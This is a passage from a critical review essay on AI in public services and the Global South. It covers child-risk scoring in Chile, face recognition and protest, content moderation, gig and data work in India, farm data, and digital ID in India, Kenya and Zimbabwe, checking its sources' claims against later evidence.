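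Contact with SENAME is also a biased measure of harm, because agencies see more of poor families. *Risk Scoring Children in Chile* (2022), by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, reports that the developers admitted the tool was worse at identifying children at risk in richer families. CHRGJ exaggerates when it says the tool "completely ignores" these families, since the data covered private schools too. The developers also wrote that they saw no concerns about race in Chile like those in the United States, which is hard to accept because indigenous Chileans have the country's highest poverty rates.

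The government replied that the score was one source of information among several, that staff made the decisions, and that families with high scores received support. An unnecessary offer of help does less damage than an unnecessary police visit. Whether staff really make the decisions has to be tested, and Peña and Varon objected in their later work that nobody had studied how caseworkers respond to the score.

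The pilot began in March 2019. Valderrama records no public participation in the decision and no human rights impact assessment. A Spanish consultancy audited the model for bias, but the government refused to release the results. The local children's offices that were meant to use the score have since become a national programme, which should reach all 345 communes according to Subsecretaría de la Niñez's *Informe Primer Trimestre 2025* (2026). It is unclear whether the offices still use the score.

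Chile's transparency council, the Consejo para la Transparencia, has begun to ask about such systems. Its *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so an agency would not be exempt just because a human makes the decision. The council found gaps in what agencies publish, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026), and wants them to disclose what data each tool uses, what it cost and whether anyone audited it.

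### The decolonial and transfeminist critique

Peña and Varon see both systems as continuations of colonial rule, in which powerful outsiders take something of value from people and classify them without their consent. They combine this decolonial argument with transfeminism, a feminism that opposes exclusion by gender, race, class and migration together. This approach fits the Salta case, where the girls in the database were poor and many were indigenous or migrants.

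Peña and Varon first object that the ministry's software imposes an identity on girls, an objection that would apply even if the model were accurate. A girl may think of herself as a student or a member of the Wichí people, but the software classifies her as a future teenage mother, and she cannot renegotiate that label. Peña and Varon call this the replacement of "social identity" by "system identity".

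Peña and Varon also object that neither the people affected nor specialists took part in the design. They are right about the children and their parents, but the claim about specialists is too strong for Chile. The developers there held five interviews with national experts, including staff of Derechos Digitales, although the ministry approved the list of interviewees.

Their complaint about "neoliberal consortiums", their phrase for governments that buy or develop AI with companies or universities, is the least developed, and they concede that the subject "deserves further investigation". A contract with a university does not by itself show what values went into the software. *Not My AI* makes a better argument, that since the Pinochet dictatorship Chile has directed limited services to people it classifies as needy instead of guaranteeing them to everyone, and that a risk score makes this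 sorting more precise. This is an objection to targeting, with or without AI, though a state that guaranteed services to everyone would still have to decide which family to visit first.

Varon's organisation Coding Rights and MIT's Co-Design Studio developed a card game, the Oracle for Transfeminist Futures, to imagine alternatives. Workshop participants proposed values such as consent, agency, decentralisation and security, which became cards. Players use the cards to invent technologies for a future they would like. Peña and Varon suggest that people can also use one or two of the values to assess an existing project.

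They do not work through an example, so the following application to Salta is only an illustration.

- **Consent.** A family could refuse to answer the agents' questions, but it relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk. A mother who feared losing these was not free to say no. She would also have needed to know that the answers would produce a prediction about her daughter, and the daughter, who might be ten, would need some say herself.
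- **Agency.** The score informed officials about a girl but gave her nothing to act on. A project that started from agency might ask girls what they needed, offer contraception and a confidential way to report abuse, and let them see and dispute whatever the ministry recorded. It might not need a prediction at all.

Much of this could be put in terms of human rights, which the edition's introduction treats as a minimum requirement. The law already protects privacy and equality, and gives children a right to be heard. LIAA's critique is narrower, since better data and a proper test would answer it. Peña and Varon raise the prior questions of who decided to predict teenage pregnancy from the lives of poor girls, and why nobody collected data about men. People conducting a rights assessment could ask this too, but they usually start from a proposed system and ask how to make it lawful.

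The framework's weakness is that it gives no method for deciding. Peña and Varon write that their values show how a project "ranks", but they give no scale or weights. The values can also conflict. Consent and security are both on the list, but if a parent in Santiago is abusing a child, asking for the parent's consent to use the family's data may compromise the child's security.

*Not My AI* partly answers this. It replaces the open list with seven features of "oppressive AI": surveillance of the poor, embedded racism, sexist design, colonial extraction, automated neoliberal policy, precarious labour and lack of transparency. It judges that Salta's platform has all seven and Chile's has most of them, and it describes the scheme as a work in progress that users should adapt. The scheme still has no threshold for calling a system oppressive, and because extraction includes the minerals and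 energy that computers need, almost any AI system would have at least one of the features. The scheme works better as a list of questions to ask before a government buys a system than as a way to compare systems.

### Predictive policing and face recognition

García Muñoz is less opposed to the technology. He wants governments to slow down until they have evidence, designs that comply with human rights, and independent oversight. He describes crime mapping, which Marda discussed in the introduction, and software that predicts who will commit a crime. Those predictions may influence whether a suspect stays in jail before trial. Both kinds of software reproduce the biases in police records, but he gives no error rate for either. He also writes, incorrectly, that everyone in China receives a social credit score. China had blacklists and local pilot schemes, but no national score.

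Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Maps of where crime is likely remain legal. By contrast, Argentina's security ministry created a unit in July 2024 to predict crimes with machine learning. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Chile AI Justice Atlas* lists an Urban Crime Prediction System among Chile's tools.

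Most of García Muñoz's chapter is about face recognition, which compares faces on camera with a database of photographs. The choice of database can be discriminatory, as when Maricopa County in Arizona loaded every driver's licence and mugshot photograph from Honduras. Databases can also contain errors. In Buenos Aires in 2019, the camera matched Guillermo Ibarrola's face correctly, but police held him for six days because somebody had entered his identity number instead of that of a wanted man with the same name.

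García Muñoz reports that "more than 90%" of facial recognition matches at certain British events were wrong. This is a share of the alerts, not of the faces scanned. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people, and the software recognises 90% of wanted people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 9 people and wrongly flag about 100, so about 92% of its alerts would be wrong.

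| | People | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 10 | 9 |
| Not wanted | 99,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 109 |

The software wrongly flags one in a thousand people who are not wanted, but about 92% of its alerts are wrong, so an officer should distrust each alert.

The British figure is now out of date. London's Metropolitan Police reported that between September 2024 and September 2025 its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten (about 0.5%) were false. These figures don't include wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, which is not reassuring, though ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

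García Muñoz supports his claim about racial bias with error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and up to 34% for darker-skinned women. These come from a 2018 study of software that classified faces as male or female. Software can do that badly and still be good at matching two photographs of the same woman, so the figures don't prove his claim. In December 2025, the British government published better evidence from tests of the software that police used to search their national database of photographs. At a low threshold for declaring a match, it wrongly returned a candidate for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people, which supports his claim, at least for this software.

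### Protest and the right of peaceful assembly

More accurate cameras weaken García Muñoz's argument about false matches but strengthen his argument about protest, because they would help a government identify demonstrators it wanted to punish.

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly. A state may restrict it only by law, and only where this is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as public safety. García Muñoz relies on a draft interpretation of the article by the UN Human Rights Committee. According to the draft, people keep some privacy in a public crowd, face recognition can violate that privacy, and states should not impose general bans on masks. People who expect the police to identify them may stay at home, so cameras can restrict an assembly even if the police don't stop anyone from attending. The committee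 adopted the final text in July 2020 and kept the point about face recognition. Its interpretations carry authority but do not bind courts.

His main case is Hong Kong, which banned masks during the 2019 protests. He thinks the aim was to let face recognition work, but the government said it wanted to stop violent protesters from hiding their identity. Hong Kong's highest court upheld the ban in 2020. The European Court of Human Rights was more sympathetic to his argument in 2023, when it found that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's privacy and freedom of expression. Moscow police had used face recognition to trace Glukhin after he travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist.

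In March 2025 Hungary let its police use face recognition to identify and fine people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. More than 100,000 people marched anyway that June, and the police then said they would not punish participants. The turnout shows that the threat can fail when many people defy it together, though nobody counted those who stayed away. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a suspect in a serious crime, but the ban does not cover searches of recorded footage.

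Judges in Buenos Aires ruled in 2022 and 2023 that the city had introduced its system unconstitutionally, without the oversight the law required. In October 2025 a British tribunal held that UK data protection law applies to Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet for police to search. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) examines Clearview's responsibilities in Argentina and how expanding surveillance affects people's willingness to protest.

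### Automated content moderation

García Muñoz extends the argument to online speech, where platforms use AI to find and remove forbidden posts. These filters judge context poorly, as Facebook showed when it removed posts discussing an anti-Rohingya slur. Governments make this worse when they fine platforms for leaving forbidden posts up but not for wrongly removing others. If a filter wrongly blocks a post during upload, no other user sees it, so few people can notice the mistake.

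Meta, which owns Facebook, has since largely conceded the point about false positives. In January 2025 it estimated that one or two in ten of its recent removals might have been mistakes, and limited automatic scanning to illegal content and the most serious violations. For lesser violations it now waits for users to complain. The EU's Digital Services Act instead makes platforms give users a reason for each removal, disclose whether software made the decision, and let them appeal to a process that is not wholly automated. García Muñoz says little about the harmful posts that a more cautious filter would miss, and Meta's policy relies more on the people targeted by such posts to report them.

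## Fieldwork and reviews on labour, farming and development

Companies also use algorithms to watch people, often their own workers. In GISWatch's *Automating informality* (2019), Noopur Raval draws on her doctoral research among drivers and beauticians in India to ask how AI affects work in places where most of it is already insecure.

Informal work is unregistered or poorly regulated and often has no clear employer. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that it made up more than 60% of the world's employment, and in India it accounts for over 80% of jobs outside farming. Raval compares app work with what her interviewees did before, such as cleaning trucks or working in small salons, whereas Western researchers tend to compare it with a permanent job and find it worse.

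### Beauty workers in Bengaluru

In *Making a “Pro”*, Raval and Pal (2019) studied one app that sends beauticians and massage therapists to customers' homes. They interviewed workers, customers, trainers and company staff. In her dissertation, *Platform-Living* (2020), Raval says the number of workers was about 25, all women in Bengaluru, and that the company let her observe how it recruited, trained and disciplined them.

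The women valued being able to refuse work. In *Infusing Care in the Gig Economy*, Raval quotes a former salon owner who earned less through the app but could switch it off when her in-laws visited. Most of her in-laws no longer knew that she did this work. At least four women had left without notice for more than a month and returned without noticing any penalty, which a salon might not have allowed. The app let the salon owner fit paid work around her duties at home, but nothing in her account suggests that it changed who had those duties.

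Some workers also found app work more dignified. A masseuse told Raval that security guards and drivers used to proposition her on her way to work. Once she could mention a well-known app, people treated her as a company employee. Workers on several platforms knew that the pricing was opaque and the ratings unfair, but told Raval that the job was "not permanent work". They wanted to pay off a loan, buy a vehicle or start a business.

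Occupations in India have long followed caste, gender, religion and language, and migrants to the city needed connections and references to find work. Raval argues that apps let them find at least temporary jobs without these. She bases this claim mostly on other researchers' studies of migrants, drivers and couriers. In later fieldwork, she and her colleagues found that ties of kinship, language and region played a "massive role" in supporting app workers. This complicates her claim, since such ties apparently remain just as useful after an app has helped someone enter an occupation.

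Home visits arranged through the same app could raise the status of a woman leaving a salon but lower a barber's. *Men in Beauty Work and Feminization of Digital Labor Platforms* examines barbers from the Nai caste, whose ancestors had to serve higher castes. Many had run their own shops, and they found it humiliating to visit customers' homes under a platform's supervision.

Raval gives surveillance as much weight as flexibility. Platforms track workers' movements, rest times and messages, sometimes even when they have logged off, and make them take selfies to prove that they are at work. She thinks companies do this partly to reassure middle-class customers, who already regard certain castes and communities as suspect. Anwar, Pal and Hui (2020) report in *Watched, but Moving* that the companies behind two home-service apps in Bengaluru checked each worker's identity, address and police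 record, but asked customers only for a name, an email address and a phone number. Some of the 19 women they interviewed cited the company's monitoring when negotiating with relatives and customers. The researchers concluded that this helped individual women but did not change the social rules that restricted them.

Interviews like these are good for explaining why a woman prefers an app that pays her less, but they can't establish how many women do. Raval's 25 interviewees were not chosen at random, and women who had given up on the app were harder to find. Even if 20 of the 25 had praised the flexibility, it would not follow that 80% of beauty workers felt the same. Anwar and colleagues recruited workers by booking manicures and pedicures, and 17 of the 19 workers did the treatment during the interview. The interviewer was a paying customer on an app where customers rate workers, which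 may have made some women more polite about the job.

On 8 October 2021, according to Scroll.in, more than 100 women beauty workers protested about their working conditions outside the head office of Urban Company, a home-services platform. The company threatened to block their accounts, then conceded some of their demands.

More recent interviews support both parts of Raval's finding. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people who knew the industry. The workers had gained access to jobs, often because they had no better option, but did not understand how the apps set pay or penalties. Many assumed that a person made decisions that software actually made. The similar conclusions from separate studies of different services are reassuring, but even combined, these small samples can't show how common such experiences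 are.

Indian law has changed more than the findings have. Kumar and Narayanan list laws or bills in five states that provide for social security and require platforms to handle grievances and explain their algorithms. Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, enacted its law in 2025. Platforms there must usually give a worker 14 days' notice and a reason before ending the contract, and must pay a welfare fee of 1% to 5% of the worker's earnings on each transaction. Kumar and Narayanan write that the gig-work provisions of the national Code on Social Security are not yet in effect, but the government brought the code into force on 21 November 2025. The code requires platforms to contribute 1% to 2% of their turnover to a social security fund, up to a ceiling of 5% of what they pay workers. It does not make the workers employees, so they still have no right to a minimum wage.

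### Reorganising work or replacing workers

Much of the debate about AI and jobs began with a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that computers could take over 47% of American jobs. Raval thinks this picture is wrong, at least for the near future and especially for the South. She prefers "heteromation", a term from the researchers Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, which she defines as a new division of labour between humans and machines. In a taxi firm, for example, software replaces the dispatcher and sets the fare, and passengers do part of the supervisor's job by rating the driver, but a person still drives the car.

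The word has a harsher meaning in Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, where it describes how companies extract value from cheap human work done through computers. The report is about data workers, whom Raval discusses more briefly. These workers outline pedestrians so that a car can learn to recognise them, label the sentiment of a sentence, transcribe speech, remove violent posts, and check a model's answers after training. Raval points out that they often do not know what they are helping to build, which may be a surveillance system.

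Aapti Institute describes short or unwritten contracts, software that monitors keystrokes, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among people who moderate violent material. It relied on existing research and on consultations in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. This evidence is enough to establish that these conditions occur in several countries, but not to estimate the share of data workers affected. That share would be hard to measure because many workers have signed agreements not to discuss the job.

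One account from Bangladesh casts doubt on the idea that online work leads to something better. In *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), Shamim, a 27-year-old in Dhaka whom the researchers present as one of their "personas", says that after a few years "my situation has not improved much". He still hopes to start a small company.

Raval's claim that machines reorganise work more than they replace it is hardest to sustain for call centres, the kind of office work for which India became known in the early 2000s. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, put global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, which had not happened between 2009 and the peak. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs stalled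 or fell while other office work kept growing. Among call centre workers there who left for other jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success or software and data roles, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry figures cited by the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The two sets of figures are compatible. The Philippine figures come from the industry's own association and cover a wider range of work than answering calls, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. Fortune (2026) reports the economist Emma Harrington's view that better language technology makes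 it easier to trade labour across borders, which would send more work to cheaper countries.

None of this isolates the effect of AI. Punongbayan notes that firms might have hired more people without it, and that American proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring. He also cites a study in which an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains for beginners. This is reorganisation in Raval's sense, but the employer will need fewer workers if customers don't bring more issues. Whether AI reorganises work or replaces people therefore depends on demand, which Raval does not discuss.

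### Farm data and who feeds the world

Raval's interviewees earned an income from the companies that tracked them, but GRAIN, a non-profit that supports small farmers, sees little benefit for farmers when technology companies collect data about agriculture. GRAIN's *Defending food sovereignty in the digital era* starts from food sovereignty, a term the peasant movement Via Campesina introduced in 1996. The term means that the people who produce, distribute and eat food should control food policy, instead of corporations and markets.

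GRAIN opens with a one-hectare greenhouse outside Hanoi owned by Fujitsu, the Japanese computer company. Lettuces grow in sealed glass rooms, machines feed the tomatoes, and on a normal day nobody is inside. Staff can run it from Tokyo, almost 4,000 kilometres away. Fujitsu developed it with the farming arm of the Japanese retailer Aeon, which uses data from its farms to secure a steady supply for its shops. GRAIN argues that the data matter more than the saving in labour, because a few companies could collect and own information on soil, climate and water that farmers need and that should be public.

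The greenhouse is a good example of automation but a poor one of privatisation, because Fujitsu collected the data from its own plants in sealed rooms and took nothing from Vietnamese farmers by doing so.

Monsanto, the seed and chemical company, is a better example. In 2013 it bought The Climate Corporation, whose software combined weather monitoring with crop growth models to warn farmers about risks to their profits. GRAIN objects that Monsanto was privatising information that could help millions of small farmers. But much of the underlying data was public, since The Climate Corporation had built its early products on American government weather and soil data, which others could still use. Monsanto had bought the analysis and a way to collect records from its customers' fields.

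Those records could give it an advantage. For example, a seed company that can see the planting dates, seed varieties and yields of 10,000 farms could work out which farmers would lose most by changing supplier and offer them smaller discounts, while each farmer sees the results of only one farm. This would be intelligence capital in Gurumurthy and Chami's sense. GRAIN reports no case of a company setting discounts this way, or of a farmer losing access to information she used to have. Its examples show that companies want the data and have ways to get them, but not how many farmers have suffered as a result.

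GRAIN extends the argument to shops. Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods in 2017, and Alibaba opened its own supermarkets in China. People buy groceries often, so their purchases reveal a lot about them, and the retailer can use this information to develop its own brands and find the cheapest suppliers. GRAIN fears that street vendors and small farmers will lose their customers.

As a partial remedy, the European Union's Data Act has since September 2025 entitled users of connected machines, including tractors, to obtain the data the machines generate and share them with other companies. This helps farmers in Europe who own such tractors, but it leaves out most of the people GRAIN is worried about.

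The best-known number in the chapter is GRAIN's claim that small farms and agroecology can produce 70% of the world's food on less than a quarter of its farmland. GRAIN cites its own 2014 report and a leaflet on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Peer-reviewed estimates support the land figure much better than the food figure. In 2018, Vincent Ricciardi and colleagues used census and survey data from 55 countries and found that farms under two hectares produced 30% to 34% of the food supply on about 24% of farmland. In 2021, Sarah Lowder and colleagues estimated that such farms produced about 35% of the world's food on 12% of farmland.

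Part of the disagreement is about what counts as small. A two-hectare farm is fair-sized in Bangladesh but tiny in Brazil. GRAIN prefers national definitions, and in 2022 it joined other groups in criticising the lower estimates. A higher threshold raises the share. In 2016 Leah Samberg and colleagues mapped the districts of Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia where farms average less than five hectares. These districts produced over 70% of the food calories in those regions, but only a little over half of the world's. The 70% claim is too high for the whole world on any of these estimates. Small farms still produce more per hectare than large ones, which is enough to support GRAIN's argument that policy should not sacrifice them.

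### Benefits and harms by development goal

Alex Comninos, Emily Shobana Muller and Grace Mutung'u are more hopeful about technology. In GISWatch's *Artificial intelligence for sustainable human development* (2019), they review examples of AI for each of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals and pair each benefit with a possible harm. Four of the goals show the range.

| Goal | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
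|---|---|---|
| No poverty | Predicting who can repay a loan when applicants have no credit history; mapping poverty from phone records | More state surveillance through digital ID; maps too coarse to guide local policy |
| Zero hunger | Recognising disease in cassava; analysing soil | Smallholders cannot afford the technology and fall further behind |
| Clean energy | Forecasting energy use and running smart grids | Training one language model could emit more carbon dioxide than a car does in its lifetime |
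| Reduced inequalities | Detecting inequality in British cities from street photographs | A Polish benefits algorithm discriminated against mothers, disabled people and rural residents |

A review like this shows what people have tried, but it is a poor guide to what matters most, because every goal gets an entry in both columns whatever the size of the effect. The sources range from papers in *Science* to a design firm's app that tracks gender equality in meetings. Most describe a prototype or a promising result, and few measure whether anybody became healthier or less poor.

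Single results can also be wrong. The comparison with a car came from a 2019 estimate for a way of designing a model that takes an unusual amount of computing. Google researchers calculated in 2021 that the work's actual emissions were 88 times lower. Although they had an interest in the answer, they also had access to the records of the work. Companies have since trained far larger models, so the old comparison is of little use for showing that AI's emissions are either high or low.

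The three authors are stronger on the question of who produces the facts about a country. Development agencies used to rely on censuses and household surveys by national statistical offices. Following the researchers Linnet Taylor and Dennis Broeders, the three authors argue that donors are turning to companies, which can supply phone and internet records faster and more cheaply. Companies then gain influence over development policy, and their data create a second picture of the population alongside the official one.

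That picture can mislead. Suppose 60 people in a village of 100 own a phone, and each owner has two SIM cards to get cheaper calls. An operator would count 120 active cards, or 120% coverage, while a household survey would show that 40 people have no phone.

During the pandemic, Togo's government used satellite images and phone company records to choose poor people for cash payments. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method missed 4% to 21% fewer of the intended recipients than the geographic methods the government had considered. It would have missed 9% to 35% more than a full social registry, which Togo did not have. The researchers also needed ordinary surveys to train the model.

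This became more pressing in February 2025, when the United States ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had covered some 90 countries since the 1980s. The Gates Foundation later paid for part of the work to continue.

### Digital identity in India, Kenya and Zimbabwe

A digital ID system links a person's number to electronic records, often with fingerprints or face images. Almost 40% of people over 15 in low-income countries had no ID in 2018, and without one it is hard to enrol a child in school, get a loan or claim benefits. Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u recognise that digital ID can help, but they worry that a new system can exclude the same people as the old one.

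India's Aadhaar gives residents a number linked to their biometric data, and many welfare schemes require it. The chapter wrongly states that Aadhaar is available only to residents listed in the National Register of Citizens. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 entitles every resident to a number and defines a resident as someone who has spent at least 182 days of the previous 12 months in India. Under the Act, the number is not proof of citizenship. The register existed only in the state of Assam, where the final list of August 2019 left out about 1.9 million people.

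In Assam, however, the register did affect who could get an Aadhaar number. Officials took biometric data from people who were appealing against their exclusion from the register and then locked the data, so many could not get a number, including some who had made the final list. In August 2024 the state's chief minister announced that more than 900,000 of them would receive one. Weeks later he said that new adult applicants would have to show they had applied to the register, and in August 2025 his government decided to stop issuing new Aadhaar numbers to most adults. The chapter misstated the law, but its prediction that officials could use the register to keep people out of Aadhaar was correct.

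Its account of Aadhaar's governance was already out of date when it was published. It relies on a 2015 article by Taylor and Broeders, which describes a body with "little legal framework" led by a technology entrepreneur. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 gave that body a statutory basis, and the entrepreneur, Nandan Nilekani, had left in 2014. India passed a general data protection law in 2023, but most of its duties do not apply until 2027, and the government can exempt its own agencies.

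The chapter mentions the "burden of authentication failure" without estimating it. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar estimated it in the state of Jharkhand, where the government introduced Aadhaar checks for food rations in randomly chosen areas first. The checks alone did not reduce theft from the programme, but they cut the value of rations by about 10% for households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number. Because the areas were chosen at random, the economists could measure how large the harm was and who suffered it, which is not possible from a news report about one family refused its rice.

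Kenya's Huduma Namba, or "service number", was to combine a central database, a number for each person and a card for public services. The plans included DNA and GPS coordinates until the High Court intervened in 2019. Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u feared for minorities such as the Nubians, the Shona and the Makonde, whom officials vetted at length before giving them identity papers. They cited a 2007 report for this, but Kenya recognised the Makonde as citizens in 2016 and many Shona in 2020.

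Court rulings later fulfilled much of the hope expressed in the chapter. In January 2020 the High Court barred the collection of DNA and GPS data and required an adequate legal framework before Huduma Namba went ahead. In October 2021 it ruled the distribution of cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. A new government dropped Huduma Namba and launched a similar system, Maisha Namba, in 2023. Judges suspended that too, but allowed it to continue in August 2024. Campaigners had won a delay and better procedure, but the government kept its plan to give each person a single number for life.

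The chapter reports that Zimbabwe's government shared its national ID database with a Chinese company to train face recognition software. The table of development goals names the company as CloudWalk. The pictures were useful to the company because a shortage of Black faces in training data is one cause of the software's racial bias. Zimbabweans would therefore have helped to correct that bias without being asked, and the company would have owned the improved product.

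The evidence is a 2018 press article about an agreement between the two countries, and it does not show how many images were transferred. The United States restricted exports to CloudWalk in May 2020, alleging that the company had helped China monitor Uyghurs and other minorities. In December 2021 Zimbabwe adopted a data protection law that limits transfers of personal data abroad. The law may prevent another such agreement, but it gives Zimbabweans no practical way to remove their faces from a system a foreign company has already trained.
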